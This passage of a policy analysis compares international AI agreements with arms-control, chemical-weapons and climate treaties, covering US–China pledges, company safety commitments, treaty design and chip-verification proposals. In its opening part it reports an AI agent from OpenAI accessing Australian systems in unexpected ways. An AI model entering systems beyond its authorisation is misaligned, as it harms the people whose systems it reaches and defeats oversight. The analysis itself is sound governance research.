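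The American channel with China would not have helped either, because Australia is not part of it. A duty that fitted this case would require the company to report the incident to its own government, and that government to inform any country whose systems the agent had entered.

It would also help if the affected government could ask questions and expect a prompt answer, as WHO can. An Australian official who noticed odd traffic in June would have had no such right. The official might not even have known whom to ask, because an agent's requests can look like any other visitor's.

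OpenAI eventually reported the incident, although no international agreement required it to. This is some evidence that companies will disclose incidents voluntarily, but one disclosure cannot show how many similar incidents other companies have found and not disclosed.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing the agreement in two ways: that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

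A general who orders an offensive and then lets software choose several hundred targets would keep a promise that a human will approve the operation, but break a promise that a commander will confirm each strike. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, raises the question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough.

China's account contains neither version. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report of the meeting mentions no limits on military systems. The White House had not published its account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared, shortly after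 the summit.

The military promise therefore rests mainly on one interview with Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. The promise may still be real, since "human control" is broad enough to include weapons and China may prefer to keep its wording vague. But if Chinese forces launched an automated attack, Beijing could say that it had never accepted Bessent's version. The 2024 nuclear statement is firmer because both governments put it in writing.

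TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the pledge would work or how anyone would monitor it. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but not whether an officer approved it or had time to consider the decision. The gain from cheating is also likely to be larger than in the nuclear case. In a fight between drones or missile defences, the side that waits for human approval may lose, so a commander could be tempted to drop the requirement when it matters.

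On 20 November, Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Nobody has explained what these guardrails are, when the two governments will negotiate them or how they will apply, so it is too early to treat them as an agreement of any kind. Trump had opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI in his summit speech in Shenzhen, according to *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* in the Brazilian magazine Veja. The two remarks are compatible if he rejects global rules but would accept a private bargain with Xi.

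The rivalry over chips continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Sky News Arabia, *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*, 2026). That meeting gives them another chance to settle how the incident channel will work.

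### Military AI in wider talks

Governments have also tried to agree on military AI in larger groups, but support has shrunk. At a summit in The Hague in 2023, about sixty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible military use of AI. China did not endorse the more detailed text from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

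The non-binding 2026 declaration affirms human responsibility for AI weapons and calls for clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. It also encourages states to share information about their oversight of these weapons, where national security allows. The falling number of supporting states fits Downs and colleagues' argument that states leave when agreements start to require more of them. But the American absence may instead reflect the change of government in Washington, since the Trump administration is generally wary of multilateral rules on AI.

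Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014. Those talks work by consensus, as the germ weapons talks do. In November 2026 governments decided to pursue an accord by 2028, but that decision does not yet limit any weapon.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union were among the first to sign. Canada and Japan signed later, but China has not. The convention takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members.

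Parties to the convention must ensure that AI does not undermine human rights, democracy or the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, let people challenge decisions that affect them and maintain an effective oversight body. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention or address the risks in another way. The convention does not cover military activities, and parties may exempt activities that protect national security.

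Each party to the convention must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss the reports and make recommendations but cannot investigate. The convention is closer to human rights treaties than to arms control treaties. People harmed by a biased welfare algorithm, for instance, could complain to a court or a newspaper, so campaigners may be able to use the parties' reports in the way Creamer and Simmons found for the torture convention. This is unlikely to help with the risks that worry the US and Chinese governments, because the most dangerous research takes place in private companies and military programmes.

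### Company reports under the Hiroshima framework

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that collects and compares policy data, launched a reporting framework for the code in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire on seven subjects, including how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

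Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese companies, but not Meta, xAI or any of the leading Chinese developers. Some of the smaller participants do not build advanced models. The framework therefore has the same problem as the germ weapons declarations, because most participants are not the ones others most want to hear from.

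Anyone can read and dispute a company's answers, but the OECD does not check whether they are true. Companies write in their own words and can describe a policy without showing how often they follow it, so one company's answer is hard to compare with another's or with its own from the year before. Under the ozone treaty, every country reports the same figures in tonnes, which avoids this problem. AI companies might similarly report their number of incidents each year, though they would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

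### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised that by February 2025 they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. Four more companies joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

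Twelve of the twenty companies had kept the simplest promise, to publish a framework, when METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI met the February deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but published it about three months late.

The promises about conduct are harder to judge. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without the promised safety information, which it published only weeks after the release. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. The commitments appoint no one to settle such a dispute. The promise to hold back a dangerous model is weaker still, since the company sets the threshold, measures the risk and can revise the framework if it dislikes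 the result.

Sixteen companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, but the average was only a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that contain a trained model, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

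A zero means the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may guard its weights well but have good reasons not to describe how. The study therefore shows that companies give outsiders little evidence of compliance, but it does not measure how often they broke their promises.

### The White House accord

Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI on 29 September 2026. He called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but it has no legal force. It is between one government and companies based in its country, so it does not bind any other state.

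The companies that signed the accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they met officials on 3 December to set dates for carrying it out. By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models and announce a process for internal controls. These controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is what happened in Australia. The companies committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

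The external auditor is the most interesting part of the accord, because few other AI agreements give an outsider any role inside a company. AI companies hire their own auditors, just as shipowners hire the classification societies that inspect their tankers. But a shipowner who fails an inspection can lose his business, while the accord sets no penalty for an AI company that fails its audit. The published milestones also do not specify whether auditors may publish their findings or must tell the government about a serious problem.

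## A series of narrow treaties compared with one comprehensive regime

How much an agreement covers and whether anyone verifies compliance are separate choices. Governments have made both narrow and broad agreements, with and without verification. The AI agreements made so far are narrow, and none lets another state or an international body check what a government is doing. People who find them inadequate often propose changing both at once, through a broader agreement with inspections.

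| | No central verifier | Central verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Biological Weapons Convention, Mine Ban Convention, 1963 nuclear test ban | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Broad | Convention on Biological Diversity | Euratom Treaty |

The Convention on Biological Diversity covers the protection and use of all living things, and its members report on their own progress. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 covers almost every aspect of civilian nuclear energy in the European Union, from research to fuel supply, and lets inspectors enter nuclear sites at any time. Few broad treaties have inspectors, and Euratom's members already share a court and a parliament. The nearest worldwide equivalent may be civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines.

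### Chemical and biological weapons

Governments first discussed chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons first, because many armies still wanted chemical weapons and governments could not agree on how to inspect chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972, and Article IX committed its parties to keep negotiating about chemical weapons. They finished the text of a chemical weapons treaty twenty years later, in 1992.

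The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention are the most similar pair of treaties in which one has a verifier and the other does not. Each bans one class of weapon, defined by its purpose, and each has about 190 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the chemical convention, has around 500 staff, whereas four people in Geneva support the biological convention.

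The chemical convention also sets quantity thresholds. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War gas that industry now uses to make plastics, must declare it, and larger plants are open to inspection. For nerve agents, which have hardly any peaceful use, most laboratories must declare anything over 100 grams. Inspectors can measure these amounts without knowing anyone's intentions. Similar limits would work badly for germs, because a few cells can grow into a large stock within days.

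In July 2023 the OPCW announced that members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, 72,304 tonnes in all. They finished eleven years late, but inspectors had monitored the destruction. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention also had to destroy their stocks, but nobody checked, and the Soviet Union stated that it had none.

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined the convention and gave up its chemical arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had taken the last of them away by June 2014, despite the civil war.

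Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW staff found traces of nerve agents that it had omitted, and the government amended it many times. In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. OPCW members voted in 2018 to let the organisation identify those responsible for attacks itself, and it attributed several more attacks to the Syrian air force. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government let inspectors back in. The OPCW suspected that more than a hundred sites were linked to the old programme, far more than Assad had declared.

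Inspection removed most of Syria's arsenal and established who had used the rest, but it raised the chance of being caught much more than it raised the penalty. The heaviest penalties were missile strikes by the United States in 2017 and by the United States, Britain and France in 2018, neither of which the Chemical Weapons Convention authorised.

Inspectors also miss small quantities. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The following March, attackers in England used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement.

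It is hard to know how much of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons conventions comes from inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed in 1990 to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and thousands of tonnes of nerve agent are harder to hide than germ cultures. But when governments accused Syria of using chemical weapons, investigators could collect samples, interview witnesses and reach a conclusion. The biological convention had no such way to settle the Cuban and Russian complaints.

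### From general disarmament to the test ban

Nuclear arms control is the main test of whether to start with a comprehensive regime or small steps, because governments tried both. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. No state would be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted to ban the bombs first and keep its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

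In 1959 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed abolishing all armed forces within four years. Two years later, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for general disarmament, but not on what inspectors could see. The United States wanted inspectors to count the weapons each side kept as well as watch the rest being destroyed. Without that count, nobody could tell whether a country had hidden some. The Soviet Union called counting the remaining weapons espionage, which illustrates the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

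Meanwhile, governments reached agreement on smaller subjects.

| Year agreed | Agreement | What it limited | How parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | Military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Leading parties may inspect any station |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | National technical means |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Mostly national technical means |
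| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty | The spread of nuclear weapons | International inspectors, in states without the weapons |
| 1972 | First Strategic Arms Limitation agreement | Long-range missile launchers | National technical means |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Inspectors from the other side, and national technical means |
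| 1996 | Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, not in force | All nuclear tests | A worldwide network of sensors, with inspections once in force |

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty grew out of five years of talks about banning all nuclear tests. Underground tests were the obstacle, because seismic stations could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, and inspectors might have to visit the site to find out. By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering two or three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. That July, negotiators in Moscow left underground tests out of the ban and finished the treaty in less than two weeks.

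The Partial Test Ban Treaty needed no inspectors because it did not cover underground tests. Explosions in the air release radioactive debris, which aircraft could collect outside Soviet territory, and create pressure waves, which distant instruments could record. A week after the treaty took effect, the United States launched the first two Vela satellites, designed to detect nuclear explosions in space. A state that tested in the atmosphere was therefore almost certain to be caught, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never openly tested there again. France and China, which had not joined the treaty, tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

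National technical means worked less well when it was unclear who was responsible. In September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, the usual sign of a nuclear explosion. Many analysts suspect an Israeli test, perhaps with South African help. Both countries were parties to the treaty and denied involvement. A panel of scientists advising the White House thought the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. No government brought a formal case.

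The early successes do not prove that the disarmament plans failed because they were broad. Those plans were also intrusive, whereas most of the treaties that followed were narrow and needed no inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did have inspectors, but the nuclear powers did not have to admit them. Several early treaties also banned things that few governments wanted, such as bases in Antarctica or bombs in orbit. The test ban was a partial exception, since both superpowers had been testing heavily in the atmosphere until shortly before they signed it.

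### Did the early treaties lead to later ones?

Later arms treaties kept the monitoring methods of earlier ones. The 1972 agreements were the first to name national technical means, such as satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. They also set up a standing commission where officials could raise suspicions privately. By the time the superpowers agreed to inspections in 1987, they had spent fifteen years arguing over each other's satellite photographs and missile data. But Mikhail Gorbachev's new policies probably explain the inspections better than the earlier treaties do, because Soviet leaders had resisted them for decades.

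On testing itself, the narrow 1963 treaty seems to have taken the place of a broader one. Many people had opposed tests because fallout was getting into milk and children's teeth, and their protests faded once testing moved underground. President John F. Kennedy promised his generals a vigorous programme of underground tests to win their support for the treaty. More than two-thirds of all nuclear tests have taken place since then. Governments did not finish negotiating a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it is still not in force because several nuclear-armed states have not ratified it.

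Nobody can say whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have agreed on a full test ban sooner if the partial one had been unavailable. Even if they had closed the seemingly small gap between three inspections and seven, the US Senate might well have rejected a treaty that depended on inspections. The test ban suggests that people who want a series of AI treaties should be careful about which part comes first, because a first agreement that removes the harm voters notice may leave little pressure for the next.

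### A synthesis of 224 studies

Three decades of nuclear diplomacy are only one case. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combines statistical studies of many treaties. According to Steven Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the ten-year project searched 24,096 records in 11 databases and found 224 quantitative evaluations. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says only about 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

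The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, child labour and pollution, so the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). A treaty that cut pollution by 10 per cent, with a standard error of 5, would score 2, and so would one that cut it by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.5. A high score therefore means that researchers detected an effect clearly, but not necessarily that the effect was large.

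Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, maritime issues and security showed no significant overall benefit. The Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, was associated with less child labour and easier migration to new member countries, two of the largest benefits found in studies of social and civil rights.

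The team then compared four features that negotiators can add to a treaty. Outside trade and finance, treaties with enforcement mechanisms did better, but those with complaint procedures, oversight or transparency did not. Poirier told Nautilus that enforcement meant the possibility of a specific sanction from a court, committee or other legal authority. The finding fits the compliance condition, since better monitoring deters little if a state faces almost no consequences when caught.

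This is the best broad evidence available on treaty design, but it is weaker than the paper's recommendations imply. States choose which treaties include penalties and may add them when they already intend to comply, so the penalties may not be what causes compliance. Selection could also make human rights treaties look less effective than they are, if repressive governments sign them to win praise, as Poirier and Hoffman suggest. Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement mechanisms, perhaps because a country that loses sales can retaliate without a court.

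The definition of enforcement matters too. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the plan the team published in advance, counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, along with fines and legal penalties. Publishing the plan made it harder for the team to select flattering comparisons afterwards. But readers who take "enforcement" to mean only fines or trade sanctions would need to check how the team classified each treaty.

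Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. But an average over a whole subject can hide successes such as the 1963 test ban, whose leading members stopped testing in the atmosphere even though it had no formal penalties.

The synthesis barely addresses scope directly. It found that treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to have larger effects, and Poirier mentions groups of fewer than about five countries. But a small group can negotiate a broad treaty, as the founders of Euratom did.

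### When linking treaties helps

Supporters of broad regimes often argue that a state will hesitate to cheat on one rule if it could lose the regime's other benefits. Suppose that two treaties each give other states a 0.5 chance of detecting and proving a breach. Under treaty A, a state gains 2 by cheating and loses 10 if caught. Under treaty B, it gains 4 by cheating and loses 6 if caught.

| | Gain from cheating | Expected loss if separate | Result | Expected loss if linked | Result |
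|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty A | 2 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | Kept | 0.5 × 16 = 8 | Kept |
| Treaty B | 4 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | Broken | 0.5 × 16 = 8 | Kept |

If the treaties are linked, so that a proven breach of either ends both, the state risks losing 16 whichever one it breaks. Breaking both would gain it 6, but if others detect each breach independently, the chance that they catch at least one is 0.75 and the expected loss is 12. The state therefore complies with both treaties, although nobody has improved the monitoring or added a penalty.

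If the gain from breaking B rises to 12, it exceeds the expected loss of 8, so the state cheats on B, and when others prove it, treaty A collapses too. With separate treaties, the state would still have broken B, but A would have survived. In this example, linking the treaties deters the state from breaking B only while the gain from doing so is below 8.

The threat must also be believable. Other members benefit from A and may not want to end it over a breach of B. If the state thinks there is an even chance that they would end A, it expects to lose 6 from B and 5 from A, for a total of 11. Half of that is 5.5, which is still enough to protect B in the original example, but by a smaller margin.

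Governments have linked treaties to other issues, but not always to punish breaches of the treaties concerned. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the second Strategic Arms Limitation treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, and the Senate never approved it. In 2023 Russia suspended the New START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, mainly because of Western support for Ukraine. Links can therefore put a treaty at risk from unrelated disputes, even when states are complying with it. There is little statistical evidence on how the benefits of linking compare with this risk, partly because failed negotiations leave few records.

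### A framework convention for AI

Villalobos and Maas want to begin with one convention that covers most of AI and add detailed protocols later. Without it, they expect governments to split into two camps. The United States and its allies might write mild rules on model safety, while China leads poorer countries in a rival regime that stresses shared benefits and stricter limits on risk. The convention could bring in both groups with general promises on safety and benefits. It would also guarantee each state a place in later negotiations. Brazil and India long refused to join a European-drafted convention on cybercrime, partly because they had not helped to write it.

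Their other main argument is that governments do not know what AI systems will be able to do in five years, and treaties with many parties are hard to amend. A detailed treaty negotiated now could keep the wrong rules in force for decades, whereas a framework lets governments wait for better evidence.

Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that adopting a framework convention first and adding protocols later can cause long delays. The climate convention took effect in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The first protocol to the Convention on Biological Diversity took effect ten years after the convention itself, and another took effect eleven years after that. In the ozone regime, the Montreal Protocol took effect only four months after the Vienna Convention. By then scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the chemical industry was developing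 substitutes for the chemicals that deplete ozone. Villalobos and Maas also cite the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose frameworks when they are already deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too.

They therefore recommend a hybrid convention, with precise duties and a verification body where governments already agree, and general promises elsewhere. The convention would list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and give members access to markets or AI benefits only if they comply. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste used a similar structure. It set detailed rules for moving waste across borders but left liability to a protocol. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

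The hybrid plan is sensible, but it depends on finding subjects where governments agree on substance as well as wording. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions that call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. They also see growing support for prohibitions and suggest banning advanced systems that can plan far ahead and may be misaligned, meaning they may pursue goals their makers did not intend. A government can vote for such a resolution without accepting the ban, and companies already sell AI agents that work through long tasks. States may agree least about verification, so a plan to include it from the start has to overcome the obstacle that defeated the 1961 disarmament talks.

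### Separate treaties that work together

In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor describe a middle ground between a single regime and a set of unrelated treaties. They call it a regime complex, meaning a set of loosely linked agreements with no overall hierarchy. In climate policy, it includes the UN convention, the ozone treaty, development banks and clubs of large emitters. Keohane and Victor think a regime complex can adapt better than a single regime when interests differ and nobody knows which policies will work, because a group of willing states can try something without waiting for everyone else. But they warn that the parts can also conflict, or let reluctant states avoid serious commitments.

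In *Climate Treaties and the Imperative of Enforcement* (2008), the economist Scott Barrett argues for dividing the climate problem by gas and by industry. Governments can restrict trade in a refrigerant fairly easily, but they can't do the same for every product made with fossil fuel. If one treaty covers everything, the parts that are hard to enforce may hold back the rest. HFCs give his argument some support. The Kyoto Protocol grouped them with carbon dioxide and four other types of gas, and their use continued to grow. The Kigali Amendment then dealt with them separately, under a treaty that already had trade rules, a fund and nearly universal membership.

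Splitting a problem among narrow treaties works when its parts are separate enough that limits on one do not push the problem into another. The 1922 naval treaty limited the number of battleships but not of cruisers, so navies raced to build large cruisers until a second treaty limited those in 1930. The 1972 missile agreement limited launchers but not warheads, and both superpowers put more warheads on each missile. The Montreal Protocol also pushed firms from one harmful gas to another, but its members met every year and could add the replacements to the list of controlled gases.

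### Two comprehensive proposals for AI

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI has a gap of this kind. The institute is an American organisation that thinks superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to ban training any AI model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller projects would need neither.

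A limit on computing power alone would weaken every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years. After five, it would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level that requires approval. They would therefore also restrict research on better training methods, although they say restricting research is normally a bad idea.

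The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses one hazard but regulates almost every activity that leads to it. Governments would have to locate existing AI chips, track new ones and move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. Inspectors would initially have physical access to the chips. Penalties would start with diplomacy and sanctions but could go as far as disrupting another country's AI project. Scher and colleagues accept that inspections could leak secrets, that governments could abuse the monitoring, and that the United States would give up its lead.

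Scher and colleagues also accept that no government was ready to sign their proposed agreement in 2025, and they suggest reaching it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. They therefore disagree with supporters of narrow treaties partly about the final goal. As with the test ban, governments might stop at an early stage. Scher and colleagues also think delay is dangerous because chips will spread and secret state facilities may appear.

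Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty that would let projects that look dangerous continue under certain conditions. Above a threshold of computing power, an international network of government AI safety institutes would audit the model, the developer's security and its management. The institutes could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. Governments would give up much less than under a ban if the audits went well, but the auditors would have a difficult job. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests of AI models are immature and cannot certify that a system is safe.

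Their review shows that even supporters of such treaties disagree widely. Proposed thresholds run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals would let only a joint international laboratory build models above a second threshold, and others would ban the largest models outright. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler have suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months. A treaty that requires ratification of each change could not be revised that often. Members would instead have to let a standing body change the thresholds, as the US–Chinese council in Scher and colleagues' draft could, and so agree in advance to limits they have not seen.

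### One institution or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and security regimes to compare one central AI organisation with many separate ones. A central body can save effort and carry more political weight. It may also prevent forum shopping, in which a government takes its case to the body most likely to give it what it wants. But Cihon and colleagues warn that a central body could be slow and brittle, and that it is difficult to combine demanding rules with wide membership. They conclude that design matters more than whether governance is centralised, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmented governance.

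Forum shopping has had both benefits and drawbacks. Canada made a mine ban treaty possible by taking negotiations outside the UN disarmament forum, but the large military powers never joined, and they might have accepted weaker limits in the original forum. The United States and China now discuss AI incidents with each other, but neither signed the 2026 declaration on military AI in A Coruña. These direct talks may help the two countries with the most advanced systems agree sooner, but other states, such as Australia, have no say in what the two agree to report.

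Narrow agreements are usually faster to negotiate. Governments negotiated the nuclear notification convention in four months and the mine ban in little more than a year. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers almost every use of the ocean, took nine years to negotiate and another twelve to take effect. But talks on some narrow subjects stall too. In 1995 governments agreed to negotiate a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, and three decades later they had not begun serious talks.

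Delay could matter more for AI than for the sea. If an AI protocol took ten years to take effect, as the first biodiversity protocol did, and the threefold annual improvement in training methods continued, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of almost 60,000. The trend may well slow, but even a much weaker one would make the protocol's original computing threshold obsolete.

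With a single institution, one dissatisfied member can also disrupt enforcement on many subjects at once. Under the World Trade Organization, one appeals body heard disputes about farm goods, patents and services. The United States objected to how the body was interpreting the rules and blocked the appointment of new judges, so since December 2019 it has had too few to hear appeals. A government that loses a case on any of these subjects can now leave the ruling unsettled by appealing it. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up a temporary appeals process, but it binds only the countries that joined, and the United States has not.

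## Which compliance features carry over to AI agreements

The same computer chips can train a model to read medical scans or to break into power grids, and an inspector inside the building will see the same racks of machines either way. Chemical weapons inspectors have an easier job because they can test for substances such as sarin, which has no civilian use. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, an analysis of arms control data from Uppsala University, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which some earlier inspectors never had to do.

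A forbidden AI project may also leave no trace outside the computers it runs on. And rules about AI go out of date quickly. The procedures that chemical weapons inspectors adopted in 1997 still largely work, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, so AI inspectors would have to keep revising theirs.

### Why dual use is a bigger problem for AI

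Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so dual use cannot by itself explain why states limit some technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe explain the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people make it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look closely when uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also widely used, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the agreement.

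| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections and can tolerate them |
| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: states rely on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: a "dead zone" |

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies this way and found that states had failed to reach agreements on almost all of those in the dead zone. Anti-satellite weapons are their main example. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban, because some spacecraft built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspectors could have examined the spacecraft, but the administration thought this would reveal too much about American space systems.

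They also put AI in the dead zone. A rival may have to read a program's code to tell whether it is military, and a government that allowed this might expose other weapons or commercial products. They therefore suggest that states agree to limit what AI systems do where others can observe it, rather than what states may build. The drawback is that nobody can respond to a violation until it has caused damage.

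Their argument is persuasive for military software, such as a program that selects targets, but weaker for training the largest models, which takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. Large training runs resemble uranium enrichment in that few organisations can do them, even though the product has many uses.

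### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

Scher and Thiergart propose starting with a register in which every owner would declare how many AI chips it has and where they are. Inspectors would visit to compare serial numbers with the register. Cameras and guarded exits would show whether anyone moved the chips between visits.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and its operator has secretly removed 500. If inspectors pick 50 serial numbers at random, the chance that all 50 chips are present is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so they would discover the removal about 92 per cent of the time. If the operator had removed only 100 chips, inspectors would discover it about 40 per cent of the time.

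A chip could also report its own location. Servers around the world would send it a message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. However, each chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and a state that extracted the key could have another device answer from the declared location. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips could withstand such an attack, and thought secure ones were at least two years away.

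In their view, physical inspection was already feasible if governments would allow it. The hardest part would be counting the AI chips at the start, because millions were already in use and nobody had kept a central record of them.

### Checking what the chips are doing

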